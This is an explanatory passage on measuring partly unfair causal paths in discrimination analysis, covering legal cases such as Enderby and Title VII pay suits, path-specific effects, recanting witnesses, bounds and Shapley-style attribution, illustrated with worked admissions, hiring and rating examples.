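Roemer and Trannoy describe two ways of classifying sex. On the control view, sex is a circumstance because nobody controls it. On the preference view, society should respect well-informed preferences whatever produced them, and since sex influences preferences, its effects count as matters of personal responsibility. Discouraged women may not have been well informed, so the steering may still be unjustified even on the preference view.

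A person's age at the time also matters. Roemer and Trannoy suggest treating everything a child has achieved by the age of consent as a circumstance, because nature and nurture explain all of it and the child controls neither. In graduate admissions, the mathematics a woman took at school would then count as a circumstance, but her application at 22 would not automatically count as one.

Barry's view is attractive for an admissions office because a girl who took 4 courses probably knows about as much mathematics as a boy who took 4, and treating her as if she had taken 6 doesn't teach her the rest. Roemer designed his method for choosing public policies, such as how to fund schools, and a government can compensate people in ways that a single college can't. That is a reason to be cautious about applying his share directly to an admissions decision, though it doesn't make the underlying disadvantage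 fair.

*Effort as Responsibility* objects that Roemer relies on too strong a notion of control. Very little in anyone's life comes purely from their own actions, and counting a person's ability to cope with injustice as "background" seems odd. A woman who ignored her teachers' advice arguably deserves credit for that, even if a supportive parent made it easier.

Rank within a type measures effort properly only if the analyst has recorded the relevant circumstances. If some girls had hostile teachers and the data don't identify them, those girls will appear to have made less effort, and the analyst will attribute part of the unfairness to their own choices.

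### How much the choice between them matters

Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2013) measured the difference using survey data on health. For Barry's view, they regressed health on circumstances and lifestyle. For Roemer's, they first predicted lifestyle from circumstances, then replaced lifestyle in the regression with the part that circumstances did not predict. The coefficient on lifestyle stays the same, while the coefficient on circumstances grows by βδ. They concluded that the choice of principle "makes little difference" to the relative contributions of circumstances and effort. According to Bricard and colleagues, circumstances accounted for about 46% of health inequality in France under either view.

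Bricard and colleagues then applied the method to 20,946 people aged 50 to 80 in 13 European countries. Circumstances included the main earner's occupation, the number of books at home, childhood hunger, and the parents' longevity and habits. Effort meant smoking, obesity and inactivity. The figures below give the percentage share of circumstances in the inequality in self-rated health that circumstances and effort together explained.

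| | Barry | Roemer |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 countries | 49.2% | 57.4% |
| Belgium | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| France | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| Switzerland | 40.9% | 42.5% |

The Swiss difference is not statistically significant. Both French figures are far above the earlier 46%, so in France the data and calculation method seem to have mattered more than the philosophy.

The gap between the two views is modest here because little of the effect of childhood runs through these lifestyles. Having a senior manager rather than an unskilled worker as the family's main earner raised the chance of good health by 5.4 percentage points on Barry's view and 6.1 on Roemer's, which includes the 0.7 points that ran through lifestyle. In the invented admissions figures, 12 of the 19 points run through the choice of department, so counting that path as unfair raises the unfair effect from 7 points to 19. An assessor should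 therefore calculate both figures for the path in question rather than assume the gap is as small as it was for health. The health model also explains only about 14% of the variation in health, and its estimates are associations that unmeasured causes could distort.

### A proportionate answer in European law

In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the European Court of Justice accepted that a pay difference can be justified in part. Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year, while a pharmacist at an equivalent level earned £14,106. Speech therapists were almost all women, and pharmacists were mostly men. The English courts assumed for the sake of argument that the two jobs were of equal value. The disputed causal path runs from sex through profession to pay.

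Part of the explanation offered for the gap was a shortage of pharmacists. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had found that the state of the job market played some part, and considered this enough to justify the whole gap. The Court of Appeal asked the European Court of Justice whether a shortage that explained only part of the gap would justify all of it, only that part, or none.

The European Court of Justice answered that if a national court can work out precisely what proportion of the extra pay is due to market forces, the gap is "objectively justified to the extent of that proportion". Suppose that shortages explained £1,000 of the £4,000 difference. The unjustified share would then be 0.75, or £3,000 a year. If the national court can't find a precise proportion, it has to judge whether market forces were significant enough to justify part or all of the gap. A court with weak data could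 therefore reach the same answer as the tribunal.

The burden of proof also affects the share. Once significant statistics show an appreciable pay gap between a mostly female job and a mostly male job of equal value, the employer has to justify the gap, and any part that nobody can explain counts against the employer. An assessor following *Enderby* would start with u at 1 and lower it as the employer produced evidence, which can give a higher u than a best estimate would.

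The judgment also goes beyond the narrow standard of responsibility. Separate collective bargaining had set pay for each profession, and neither process discriminated on its own. The European Court of Justice held that this was not a sufficient justification, because an employer could otherwise avoid equal pay by bargaining separately.

But the judgment doesn't address why the market paid pharmacists more. If other employers undervalue jobs that women usually do, the market rate for speech therapists will reflect that, and an employer that matches the rate will pass the bias on. Some of the "justified" £1,000 could still be unfair on Cohen's view of choice, or on any standard that isn't limited to the employer.

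### Tainted variables in American courts

In American pay cases, the argument has more often been about whether a variable belongs in the regression at all. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, and plaintiffs often support their claims by comparing the pay of men and women with similar experience, education and so on. *Title VII, Multiple Linear Regression Models, and the Courts* (1983) describes a tainted variable as one that conceals the effects of the defendant's discrimination. This is narrower than the usual meaning in causal work, which covers discrimination by anyone, and it fits the standard that employers are responsible only for their own conduct.

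The same article distinguishes an employee's type of job, such as engineer or secretary, from their level in the hierarchy. Forces outside the firm largely determine the type, so it usually belongs in the regression. The employer decides the level through hiring and promotion, so including it may hide the discrimination the plaintiff alleges. Courts drew a similar distinction for ratings and similar records. One appeals court rejected merit ratings as a variable because the supervisors who gave them were overwhelmingly white. Another court accepted disciplinary records because nobody had shown that the employer disciplined people unfairly.

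Deciding whether to control for academic rank was particularly difficult. *Subjectivity in Academic Salary Decisions* compares two cases decided about a year apart. In the first, against Montana State University, the plaintiffs' expert left out rank because he thought it depended on sex, and the court accepted this. In the second, against Swarthmore College, the court thought leaving out rank was unjustifiable, and the plaintiffs' initial case failed once the court held rank constant.

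Suppose women at a university earn $2,000 less than men with similar experience, but only $800 less than men of the same rank, so $1,200 of the gap comes through rank. Keeping rank in the regression gives an unfair gap of $800, and dropping it gives $2,000. If biased promotion explains a third of the effect through rank, the unfair gap is $1,200, which is the $800 plus $400 from biased promotion.

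Guidance from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) suggests that a study's purpose should determine whether it includes tainted variables. A study of pay alone should include the relevant ones, while a study of the overall effect of gender, including its effect on promotion, may leave them out. The guidance also cites Dean and Clifton's objection that correcting salaries without regard to rank amounts to paying the average woman as though she had been promoted at the same rate as the average man. That may be the wrong remedy if some of the difference in promotion was fair. Even if all of it was unfair, a raise does not fully compensate a woman who should be a full professor.

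*Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University*, a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, concerned the university's attempt to correct a pay gap between male and female professors. Its study compared men and women with the same rank, tenure status, experience and type of degree. Women earned $1,354 less in the 1989 analysis and $1,982 less in the 1991 analysis. The university approved more than $440,000 in raises for women, and five male professors sued.

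The university had always based raises on merit, including teaching and publications, but its study left these out as too hard to quantify. It argued that rank, tenure and experience already reflected them. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back because the adequacy of those stand-ins was a disputed question of fact. Judge Luttig thought the study inadmissible because it assumed that men and women performed equally, which was the question to be answered. He quotes the dissent as saying that if performance measures did show a difference, the only proper conclusion would be that the measures favoured one sex. In effect, Luttig treated the path through performance as wholly fair, while the dissenters treated it as wholly unfair.

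Judge Wilkins came closer to a partial answer. The university had calculated the fund by multiplying the average gap by the number of women and adding benefits. He pointed out that if the missing variables explained even some of the gap, the fund was too large. If performance explained a quarter of the gap, for instance, a quarter of the fund would have been unjustified. But he used this as a reason to reopen the case and did not propose a share.

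In an earlier case about a union's allocation of work, the court gave less weight to partial explanations. In the plaintiffs' regression, minority workers got 109 fewer hours a year. The defendants added variables such as skills and willingness to travel, which explained 28% of the gap and reduced it to 79 hours. The court held that these additions didn't discredit the plaintiffs' regression. That makes sense if the only question is whether there was discrimination, since 79 hours remained unexplained. But an assessor who has to say how much of the path was unjustified can't ignore the other 30 hours.

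### Business necessity

Title VII also covers practices that have unequal results without any intent to discriminate, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a practice is illegal if it is unrelated to job performance. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. An employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an employee can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would meet the same need with less unequal results.

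Business necessity applies to the practice as a whole, but the rule about alternatives allows something like a partial judgment. Suppose a lifting test lowers women's hiring rate by 10 points, and a test with a lighter weight would serve the employer just as well while lowering it by 6. The extra 4 points serve no business need, which suggests an unjustified share of 0.4. A court could find against the heavier test without calculating that figure.

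The business necessity standard is also limited to what the organisation needs. A bank may need to know an applicant's salary even if the applicant earns less because a previous employer discriminated against them. The bank's use of salary can then be lawful even though the applicant's disadvantage is still unfair.

By 2026, American and European policy had moved in different directions. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The executive order couldn't repeal Title VII, so employees could still sue on these grounds themselves, and business necessity remained the employer's defence.

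The European Union's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive gave member states until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law. It requires larger employers to report pay gaps. If men's and women's average pay differs by at least 5% within a category of workers, the employer must justify the difference on objective, gender-neutral grounds or correct it within six months. Otherwise it must carry out a pay assessment jointly with workers' representatives. Suppose an employer has a 7% gap and can justify 3 points of it. Following *Enderby* would mean accepting the 3 points and requiring the employer to account for the other 4, though the 5% threshold doesn't itself determine how to treat a partial justification.

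### Conditions for allowing a variable

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a regulator could apply business necessity to an automated system. A bank that wants to use salary in its lending decisions, even though salary is correlated with gender, asks the regulator to class salary as an "allowed" variable. The bank has to show a business necessity and collect data to support it. It might argue that its decisions without salary would be so poor that it would stop lending. The regulator makes the final decision, perhaps after hearing from other interested parties.

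The bank also has to disclose how it computes each input. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that gets permission to convert salaries into its own currency units and then changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. The variable would still be called salary, but the bank could use it to decide entirely by gender.

A system is fair, on their definition, if changing the sensitive attributes never changes anyone's decision while the allowed variables stay fixed. Allowing more variables can make this test harder to pass. In their example, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everybody gets a loan, so the system is fair when no variable is allowed. If the regulator allows salary, the test keeps a woman's salary low while changing her gender. Her impulsivity becomes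 high, so the bank rejects her. The system is then unfair, because the effect through impulsivity no longer cancels the effect through salary. An assessor who changes the status of one path should therefore recheck the others.

The regulator's decision to allow a variable isn't final. Anyone who thinks a certified system is discriminatory could challenge the decision in court, and after a complaint the regulator could disallow a variable to see whether it was causing the problem. These checks also make sense for a partly fair path, but they still leave each variable either allowed or disallowed. A regulator who thinks discrimination explains 30% of the gender gap in salaries can only allow or disallow salary, and has no way to record the 30%.

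### Who should set the share

Roemer and Trannoy treat the degree of personal responsibility as a parameter that each society supplies, which they call a political approach rather than a metaphysical one. In practice, the analyst can easily end up making this choice. Roemer (2023) says in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* that the researcher must identify which circumstances are important. In the admissions table, that choice alone can move the unjustified share from 0.4 to 1.

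It seems better for a court, regulator or legislature to decide which influences count as unfair and who answers for them, and for analysts to then estimate how large those influences are. *Enderby* comes close to this arrangement, since the European Court of Justice decided that a shortage of candidates could justify higher pay and left the national court to determine how much of the pay gap the shortage explained. The organisation under assessment should supply evidence but shouldn't set the share, because it benefits from a low figure. If no public body has ruled, a committee that includes people from the affected group is probably the best substitute. Under the CAUT guidance, committee members are expected to discuss and negotiate which variables go into a pay regression, and they could do the same for a share.

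Whoever decides should choose the standard before seeing the final result. If a regulator tolerates 10 points of unfair effect in the admissions example, any share up to 0.25 passes, and it would be tempting to find reasons for 0.25. The record should also make clear which parts are moral judgements and which are estimates. For the department path, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
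|---|---|
| Party under assessment | The education system, including the college |
| Influence that counts as unfair | Teachers' steering, because teachers gave different advice to equally able pupils according to sex |
| Influence that counts as fair | The remaining preference, because the applicants were adults who knew the admission rates |
| Evidence of size | Without steering, 54% of women would apply to the harder department instead of 70% |
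| Share, and who set it | 0.4, set by the regulator after hearing from applicants and the college |
| Disagreement | One member would also count the remaining preference as unfair, for a share of 1 |
| When to reconsider | If a new survey changes the 54%, or a court rules on responsibility for steering |

A new survey would change only the evidence and the share calculated from it. A court ruling that the college isn't responsible for what schools did would change which party is being assessed, and the share could fall to 0 even if the survey figures stayed the same.

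## Splitting the path by adding variables to the graph

The share of 0.4 for the department path depends on an estimate that 54% of women, instead of 70%, would apply to the harder department if teachers stopped steering them. One way to get such an estimate is to measure preference and steering as separate variables. The arrow A→D then becomes two chains, A→P→D and A→S→D, where P is whether the applicant prefers the harder department's subject and S is whether teachers steered them towards it. If the split works, each chain can be labelled either fair or unfair, without choosing a percentage.

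### The department path as two chains

Suppose a survey and school records produce these figures:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the harder department's subject | 80% | 40% |
| Teachers steered them towards it | 50% | 0% |

Suppose also that 6% of people with neither influence apply to the harder department, that preference adds 60 percentage points to this chance, and that steering adds 32. Then 6 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 32 = 70% of women apply there, and 6 + 0.4 × 60 = 30% of men, as in the original example. With a for "woman" and a' for "man", the two path-specific effects are:

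- Through steering: E[Y(a, D(P(a), S(a)))] − E[Y(a, D(P(a), S(a')))] = 29% − 33.8% = −4.8 points.
- Through preference: E[Y(a, D(P(a), S(a')))] − E[Y(a, D(P(a'), S(a')))] = 33.8% − 41% = −7.2 points.

If steering is unfair and preference is fair, the unjustified share is 4.8 out of 12, or 0.4 as before, but it is now a result of the analysis. The labels are still moral judgements, and someone who called both chains unfair would get a share of 1.

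Preference and steering are this easy to separate only because their effects add up. Suppose instead that everyone who prefers the subject or is steered by teachers applies to the harder department. If 54% of women and 30% of men prefer it, and teachers steer 35% of women whatever their preference, about 70% of women still apply there. But some women now have both reasons, and removing only one would not change where they apply. Stopping the steering lowers the share of women who apply there by 16 points. If the analyst first gives women the same preferences as men, stopping the steering lowers it by 24.5 points. The unjustified share is therefore about 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the order. The lower figure seems right for an assessor whose complaint is about steering, because it shows what would happen if teachers stopped and women's preferences stayed as they are.

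### Data for the new variables

Surveys should ask about preference before people apply, and ideally before they get any advice, since people who have already applied may describe the choice as more their own than it was. Advising records are probably better evidence of steering than memory, because they can show whether teachers gave different recommendations to girls and boys with the same marks.

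A biased performance rating needs blind re-scoring, in which new raters judge the same work without knowing who did it. Suppose men average 7 out of 10 from both managers and blind raters, while women average 6 from managers and 6.6 from blind raters. The managers' bias then explains 0.6 of the 1-point gap, and the other 0.4 reflects the work itself. That 0.4 may also be partly unfair, because blind raters can't detect unfairness that affected the work, such as duller assignments for women.

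Each added variable also requires an assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both it and the application. Parents might encourage a daughter's interest in engineering and argue with the teacher who discourages it. The records will also miss some steering, such as a remark after class. Keeping a direct arrow A→D in the new graph is safer because it shows whatever the new variables fail to explain. If preference and steering explained only 30 of the 40 points by which women's and men's applications differ, the other 10 would stay on the direct arrow, which would still be mixed and would account for 3 points of the difference in admission.

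### When to stop

Testing specialists have a similar problem when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, discuss a basketball question from the SAT, an American college admissions test, that about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. They ask how a girl would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys, which people could change, rather than how she would have done as a boy. They similarly divide being an English-language learner into knowledge of English vocabulary and comprehension of teaching in English. A pupil who doesn't know that a tricycle has three wheels may fail an algebra question for reasons unrelated to algebra.

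Suk and Lyu use separable effects, a method that assigns each component of the protected attribute to its own path. The components only have to be things that somebody could meaningfully change, so the analyst can discuss them with teachers or test writers and perhaps run an experiment that changes them. In the existing data, however, the components always vary together, because every girl has the "girl" value of each. The claim that a component acts along only one path is therefore an assumption that needs support from outside the data.

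Asking what somebody would have to change is also a good test for a new variable in the admissions graph. For steering, they would have to change what teachers say. But some teachers may have advised girls against engineering because the girls had taken fewer mathematics courses, and would have given a boy with the same record the same advice. Steering can therefore be split again into one chain through courses and one for the difference in treatment. In the school mathematics example, girls took fewer courses partly because of biased marking and partly from preference, so the chain through courses is mixed as well. Preference is harder to judge, because more data won't settle whether a woman's interests at 22 count as her own.

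So splitting rarely ends with pure variables, but it can reasonably stop when another split would make little difference to the result. If a quarter of the effect of steering runs through courses, that chain accounts for 1.2 points of admission, so dividing it further can't change the unfair total by more than that. If sampling error is 2 points either way, another survey isn't worth running. The preference chain accounts for 7.2 points, so a disagreement about preference matters much more, and the assessor will have to handle it with a moral standard or a numerical share.

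### The recanting witness

Splitting can also fail when the analyst has measured every variable perfectly. Suppose sex, A, influences education, L, which influences hiring, Y, in two ways. Education gives people skill, K, which the assessor accepts as a reason to hire, and the prestige of a well-known school, R, which the assessor doesn't accept. The fair path, A→L→K→Y, and the unfair path, A→L→R→Y, both begin with the arrow A→L.

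To isolate the unfair path, the analyst has to change sex only in its effect on prestige. The hiring rate would be the average of Y(K(L(a')), R(L(a))), where an applicant has the skill from their education as a man and the prestige from their education as a woman. Education therefore has two values at once for the same person. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, called such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

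They proved that the effect along the chosen paths is not identifiable if there is a variable, other than A, with these properties:

- A chosen path leads to it from A.
- A chosen path leads from it to the decision.
- Another path leads from it to the decision, and the analyst has not chosen that one.

If no such variable exists, and no hidden factor influences two of the variables in the graph, the effect is identifiable. A study of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, illustrates both cases. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also through the antibiotics that patients take for it, so the effect of AZT through antibiotics can't be isolated. The effect through painkillers can be, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

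*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the criterion as a rule that is easier to apply: each arrow out of A can carry only one value of A. The split into preference and steering follows this rule, because A→P and A→S are different arrows and each has one label. The split still works if steering changes what girls prefer, because every path that starts with A→S is unfair. It fails if teachers respond to preference, for instance by pushing a girl who mentions liking literature further away from engineering. A→P then starts both a fair path (she applies for what she likes) and an unfair one (teachers push her further toward what she likes), so preference becomes a recanting witness.

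### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

It may seem that a good enough experiment would solve this. Avin and colleagues show that it would not, by constructing two models that agree on the result of every possible experiment and disagree on the path-specific effect. In terms of hiring, their models correspond to two populations:

| Would get a degree | First population | Second population |
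|---|---|---|
| Only as a man | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only as a woman | 1/3 | 0 |
| Either way | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither way | 0 | 1/3 |

In both cases, two-thirds of people would have a degree if they were men, and one-third would if they were women. A degree always brings skill and prestige. The employer hires everyone who has either, plus half of everyone else, so it hires 83% of men and 67% of women.

If everybody had the skill they would have as a man and the prestige they would have as a woman, everyone in the first population would have one or the other, and the employer would hire them all. The effect along the prestige path would be +17 points. In the second population, a third of people would still have neither, the hiring rate would stay at 83%, and the effect would be 0. An auditor can't tell which effect is right without knowing how many people would have a degree both as a man and as a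 woman. Even if researchers could assign sex at random, they would see each person's education only as a man or only as a woman.

If the auditor adds the assumption that anyone who would get a degree as a woman would also get one as a man, only the second population fits. That may be plausible where women face obstacles at every stage, but it is less plausible if some families send daughters to university and sons into the family business. The hiring data can't show whether the assumption holds.

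Part of the problem may also be solvable without this assumption. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains that when the witness is observed, the effect that goes only through the later mediator is identifiable, provided that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. If famous schools also recruit fewer women among equally educated applicants, the graph gains an arrow A→R, and the auditor can measure the effect along A→R→Y. The auditor still cannot measure the part of the prestige effect that passes through education.

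Adding a variable to the graph can therefore remove an answer the analyst seemed to have. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) points out that this goes against the intuition that more information is better, and proposes a different definition of a path's effect to avoid it. I'd be wary of drawing that lesson from the hiring case.

If an analyst leaves education out of the graph, it remains a hidden shared cause of skill and prestige, so the earlier answer was probably already wrong.

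It often helps to ask instead what would happen if the employer changed its practice. If the employer stopped giving any weight to prestige, it would hire 83% of men and 67% of women in both populations, because everyone with prestige also has skill. The gap would stay at 17 points. This result shows what the change would achieve, though it is not the path-specific effect. Calculating it doesn't require assuming that one person has two different educations at once.

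### Why a linear model gives an answer

Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can still be identifiable in linear models when there is a recanting witness. Suppose being a woman lowers education by one year on average, and each year of education raises the chance of being hired by 3 percentage points through skill and 2 through prestige. The effect of being a woman is then −3 points along the fair path, through skill, and −2 along the unfair path, through prestige. Calculating these effects requires only the average education of women and of men, not knowledge of which people would have had more education as men.

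In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) set out the assumptions that make this possible. With a linear model of the outcome, we only need to assume that the witness and the later mediator don't interact, meaning that prestige has the same effect on the outcome at every level of education. If they do interact, a fully linear model can still give an answer if we assume that the protected attribute changes everyone's education by the same amount, at least among people with the same background characteristics. Once we know that amount, we can work out the education each person would have had with the other value of the protected attribute.

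Analysts can partly check for an interaction by comparing how much prestige helps more and less educated applicants. They can't check whether sex changes everyone's education equally, because they never see the same person's education under both conditions. Both assumptions fail for the employer in the two populations, because prestige doesn't help an applicant who already has skill, and sex changes some people's education but not others'. Software for linear models will still print a figure for the prestige path, and an auditor who reports it should say that it depends on these assumptions.

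### Substitutes and bounds

A newer approach replaces the quantity that cannot be estimated from data with one that can. It uses a "recanting twin", which is a value of education drawn at random from people with the same background under the other condition. In the hiring example, the analyst pairs an applicant's own prestige with the skill of a randomly chosen person. The resulting effect is zero if the path affects no one, and it has the right sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction.

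In both populations above, the twin method gives an effect of −5.6 points along the prestige path, because the hiring rate falls from 94.4% to 88.9% when prestige comes from women's education instead of men's. The effect defined with each person's own two educations was +17 points in one population and 0 in the other. An auditor who mistook the twin figure for that effect would conclude that the path harms women, when it helps them or makes no difference.

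The problem also occurs outside this artificial example. Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings with nonlinear models, in which a path could help some people and harm others. The twin and original effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases, and in which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. These rates depended strongly on the correlation between a person's two possible values of the witness, which nobody can observe. The twin method also leaves a separate term for the witness, so its path effects need not sum to the total, which makes it awkward for calculating a share.

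Calculating bounds is a more cautious approach. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divide people into types according to how they would respond to each condition, as the table of degrees does. They then calculate the smallest and largest effects possible across all mixtures of types that fit the data. For the hiring example, the range is 0 to +17 points. If a regulator tolerates effects of up to 10 points in either direction, the verdict under the paper's rule is "uncertain", because only part of the range is within the limit.

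Some bounds are much more informative than others. In one artificial dataset, the true effect was 0.179, and an earlier method could only place it between −0.261 and 0.266. Wu and colleagues narrowed this range to between 0.177 and 0.184, clearly above their limit of 0.1. In another dataset, where a hidden factor influenced several variables, they estimated effects for people with particular characteristics. All four ranges were 100 percentage points wide and included both large harms and large benefits, which gives an assessor almost nothing to act on.

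### Scoring the unfairness of an arrow

Since a mixed arrow is hard to split, a score for the arrow itself would be useful. In *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal*, Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2021) propose one called edge unfairness ("edge" is another word for an arrow in a graph). They want to help agencies with limited budgets decide which source of unfairness to tackle first. For instance, if the arrow from race to literacy contributes heavily to unequal bail decisions, an agency might fund scholarships.

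The score starts from edge flow, which measures how strongly one value of a variable favours a value of the next variable along an arrow. The analyst takes the direct effect, averages it over the alternatives, and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. In the admissions example, being a woman rather than a man raises the chance of applying to the harder department by 40 percentage points. If half the applicants are women, the average is +0.2 for the harder department and −0.2 for the easier one. The flow from "woman" to "harder department" is then e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2), or about 0.6. An arrow with no effect would have a flow of 0.5 here, so a positive flow doesn't by itself indicate influence.

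Next, the analyst fits a model that predicts the second variable from the flows along all the arrows into it. Edge unfairness is the average change in the predicted probability when the flow along one arrow is set to zero, per unit of flow:

edge unfairness = average of |probability with the flow − probability without it| / flow

A high score means the arrow contributes a lot to the variable it points to. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that if every arrow out of the sensitive variables has a score of zero, those variables have no total effect on the decision. Their earlier paper, *A Causal Linear Model to Quantify Edge Flow and Edge Unfairness* (Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran, 2020), proved this only for a linear model that fits without error.

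The analyst must already have the causal graph, the probabilities for each variable given its causes, and a list of sensitive variables. Every variable in the graph must be observed, and there can be no hidden common causes. The method treats every arrow out of a sensitive variable as a potential source of unfairness. Ravishankar and colleagues explain the word "potential" with the arrow from gender to employment. They consider it unfair if mixed schools rejected somebody because of gender and fair if the area had only single-sex schools, but the score cannot distinguish these cases.

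They tested the method on 625 versions of an invented bail system, each with different weights on the arrows. The variables were race, gender, age, literacy, employment, case history and the bail decision. The scores mostly followed the weights, as they should: when the arrow from race to bail had a weight of 0.5, its score was between 0.35 and 0.43. To rank the arrows, the method also uses an upper limit on total unfairness, which worked less well. Lowering the limit reduced the actual unfairness when the scores were small, but the relationship weakened when other arrows were also strongly unfair, which may be when an agency most needs a ranking. The experiments tested whether the score recovers an arrow's strength, not whether it matches anyone's judgement of injustice.

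Because the edge unfairness score depends only on probabilities, it can't show how much of a partly fair path is unfair. In the admissions example, steering could explain none, 16 points or all of the 40-point difference in applications, making the unjustified share 0, 0.4 or 1, but the arrow A→D from sex to department would get the same score each time. Edge unfairness can still help an agency compare arrows that it has already judged unfair, such as teachers' steering and biased admissions.

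## Putting a number on the unjustified share

If nobody has measured preference and steering separately, the assessor must keep the mixed arrow and assign it an unjustified share, u, using one of the standards described earlier. The assessor must then convert that share into a correction to people's records and a number of points in the decision.

### Correcting part of a mediator

Chiappa and Isaac give a formula for an arrow that is wholly unfair. In a linear model, a mediator D depends on the protected attribute A and on everything particular to the person, ε:

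D = θ₀ + θA + ε

For someone with attribute a and mediator value d, the analyst works out ε from the record, keeps it fixed, and recomputes D with the other attribute, a'. The result is the corrected mediator:

d − θ(a − a')

Suppose A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and women's performance ratings are 10 points lower on average, so θ is −10. A woman with a rating of 62 gets a corrected rating of 72, and the analyst uses 72 to predict the decision.

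For a partly fair arrow, the natural extension is to remove only u times the group effect:

d − uθ(a − a')

This version follows from Chiappa and Isaac's method, although they don't propose it. The analyst splits θ into a fair part, (1 − u)θ, and an unfair part, uθ, and changes A only in the unfair part. Setting u to 1 gives their formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the rating unchanged. With u = 0.4, the rating of 62 becomes 66. If each rating point adds 0.5 points to the decision score, the path lowers women's scores by 10 × 0.5 = 5 points on average, of which 2 are unfair and 3 are fair.

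The analyst could instead lower men's ratings by 4 points, or move each group 2 points toward the other, and the gap would shrink by the same amount. Chiappa and Gillam faced this choice when they altered the Berkeley data to favour men and disadvantage women. Since the added bias affected both sexes, they used neither as the baseline and averaged over the two.

A choice of department has no halfway value, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. One option, also an extension, is to average two predictions. In the invented admissions figures, women have a 29% chance of admission with their own choice of departments and 41% with men's. Weighting the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4 gives 33.8%, the same rate that resulted from removing the steering when preference and steering were separate variables.

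Both corrections depend on the model being right. Chiappa and Gillam warn that if the fitted model doesn't match the process that produced the data, the predictions will most likely remain unfair. Suppose the rating gap between men and women is 14 points among experienced staff and 6 among newcomers, and the two groups are the same size. A model with a single coefficient estimates a gap of 10 and treats any deviation from it as individual variation, which the correction leaves in place. With u = 0.4, experienced women should get 5.6 points back and newcomers 2.4, but both get 4. Chiappa and Gillam's remedy is to add a hidden variable for each mediator that needs correcting, and to penalise the model during fitting if that variable's distribution differs between women and men.

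### Two faults on the same path

A rating can be biased and also have too much influence on the decision. Suppose 20% of the rating's weight of 0.5 is excess, so a fair weight would be 0.4. The fair part of the rating gap is 6 points, so the fair effect is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points. The other 2.6 of the 5 points are unfair.

Calculating the two faults separately gives a higher figure. The bias accounts for 4 × 0.5 = 2 points and the excess weight for 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, or 3 in total. This counts the excess weight on the biased points twice, and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 is the difference between 3 and 2.6. If w is the excess fraction of the weight, the unjustified share of the whole path is

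1 − (1 − u)(1 − w) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52

The amount due to each fault depends on which is fixed first, although the total is 2.6 points either way. Fixing the ratings first removes 2 points, and then fixing the weight removes 0.6. If the weight is fixed first, that removes 1 point, and the ratings account for the other 1.6. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) discusses the same difficulty in explaining why an outcome differs between two samples. The analyst can change the mechanisms in one fixed order or use Shapley values, which average each mechanism's contribution over all possible combinations of the other changes. Here the Shapley values are 1.8 points for the ratings and 0.8 for the weight. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) uses Shapley values to divide a model's group disparity among causal paths, so that the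 contributions sum to the total.

Shapley values seem a reasonable way to divide a bill between the managers who wrote the ratings and the team that built the model. They are less useful for planning, because no single repair would remove 1.8 points. An employer deciding what to fix first should compare how much each repair would remove on its own, which is 2 points for the ratings and 1 point for the weight.

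### What "half" means when there is a pass mark

When a decision has a cut-off, as many do, even a single fault can have two different sizes. Suppose men's and women's scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, but men average 60 and women average 50. The assessor has decided that half of the 10-point gap is unfair, and the pass mark is 60.

| Women's average score | Women who pass |
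|---|---|
| 50 (no correction) | 15.9% |
| 55 (half the gap corrected) | 30.9% |
| 60 (the whole gap corrected, as for men) | 50.0% |

The first 5 points added to women's scores raise their pass rate by 15.0 percentage points, and the next 5 raise it by 19.1, because more women are then close to the pass mark. The unfair half of the score gap therefore accounts for 15.0 percentage points of the gap in pass rates if the analyst removes it first, and 19.1 if the analyst removes the fair half first. These are 44% and 56% of the 34.1-point gap in pass rates. With a pass mark of 70, the range is wider, from 32% to 68%.

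Linear models avoid this problem because the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the level of another. Pearl (2014) calls this property effect constancy in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. A pass mark removes it. Five extra points don't change the result for a woman who scored 40, but they let a woman who scored 57 pass. For the same reason, an analyst can't correct individual decisions by adding 15 percentage points to every woman's chance of passing. Chiappa and Isaac note that subtracting an average effect from a prediction matches their individual correction only in linear models.

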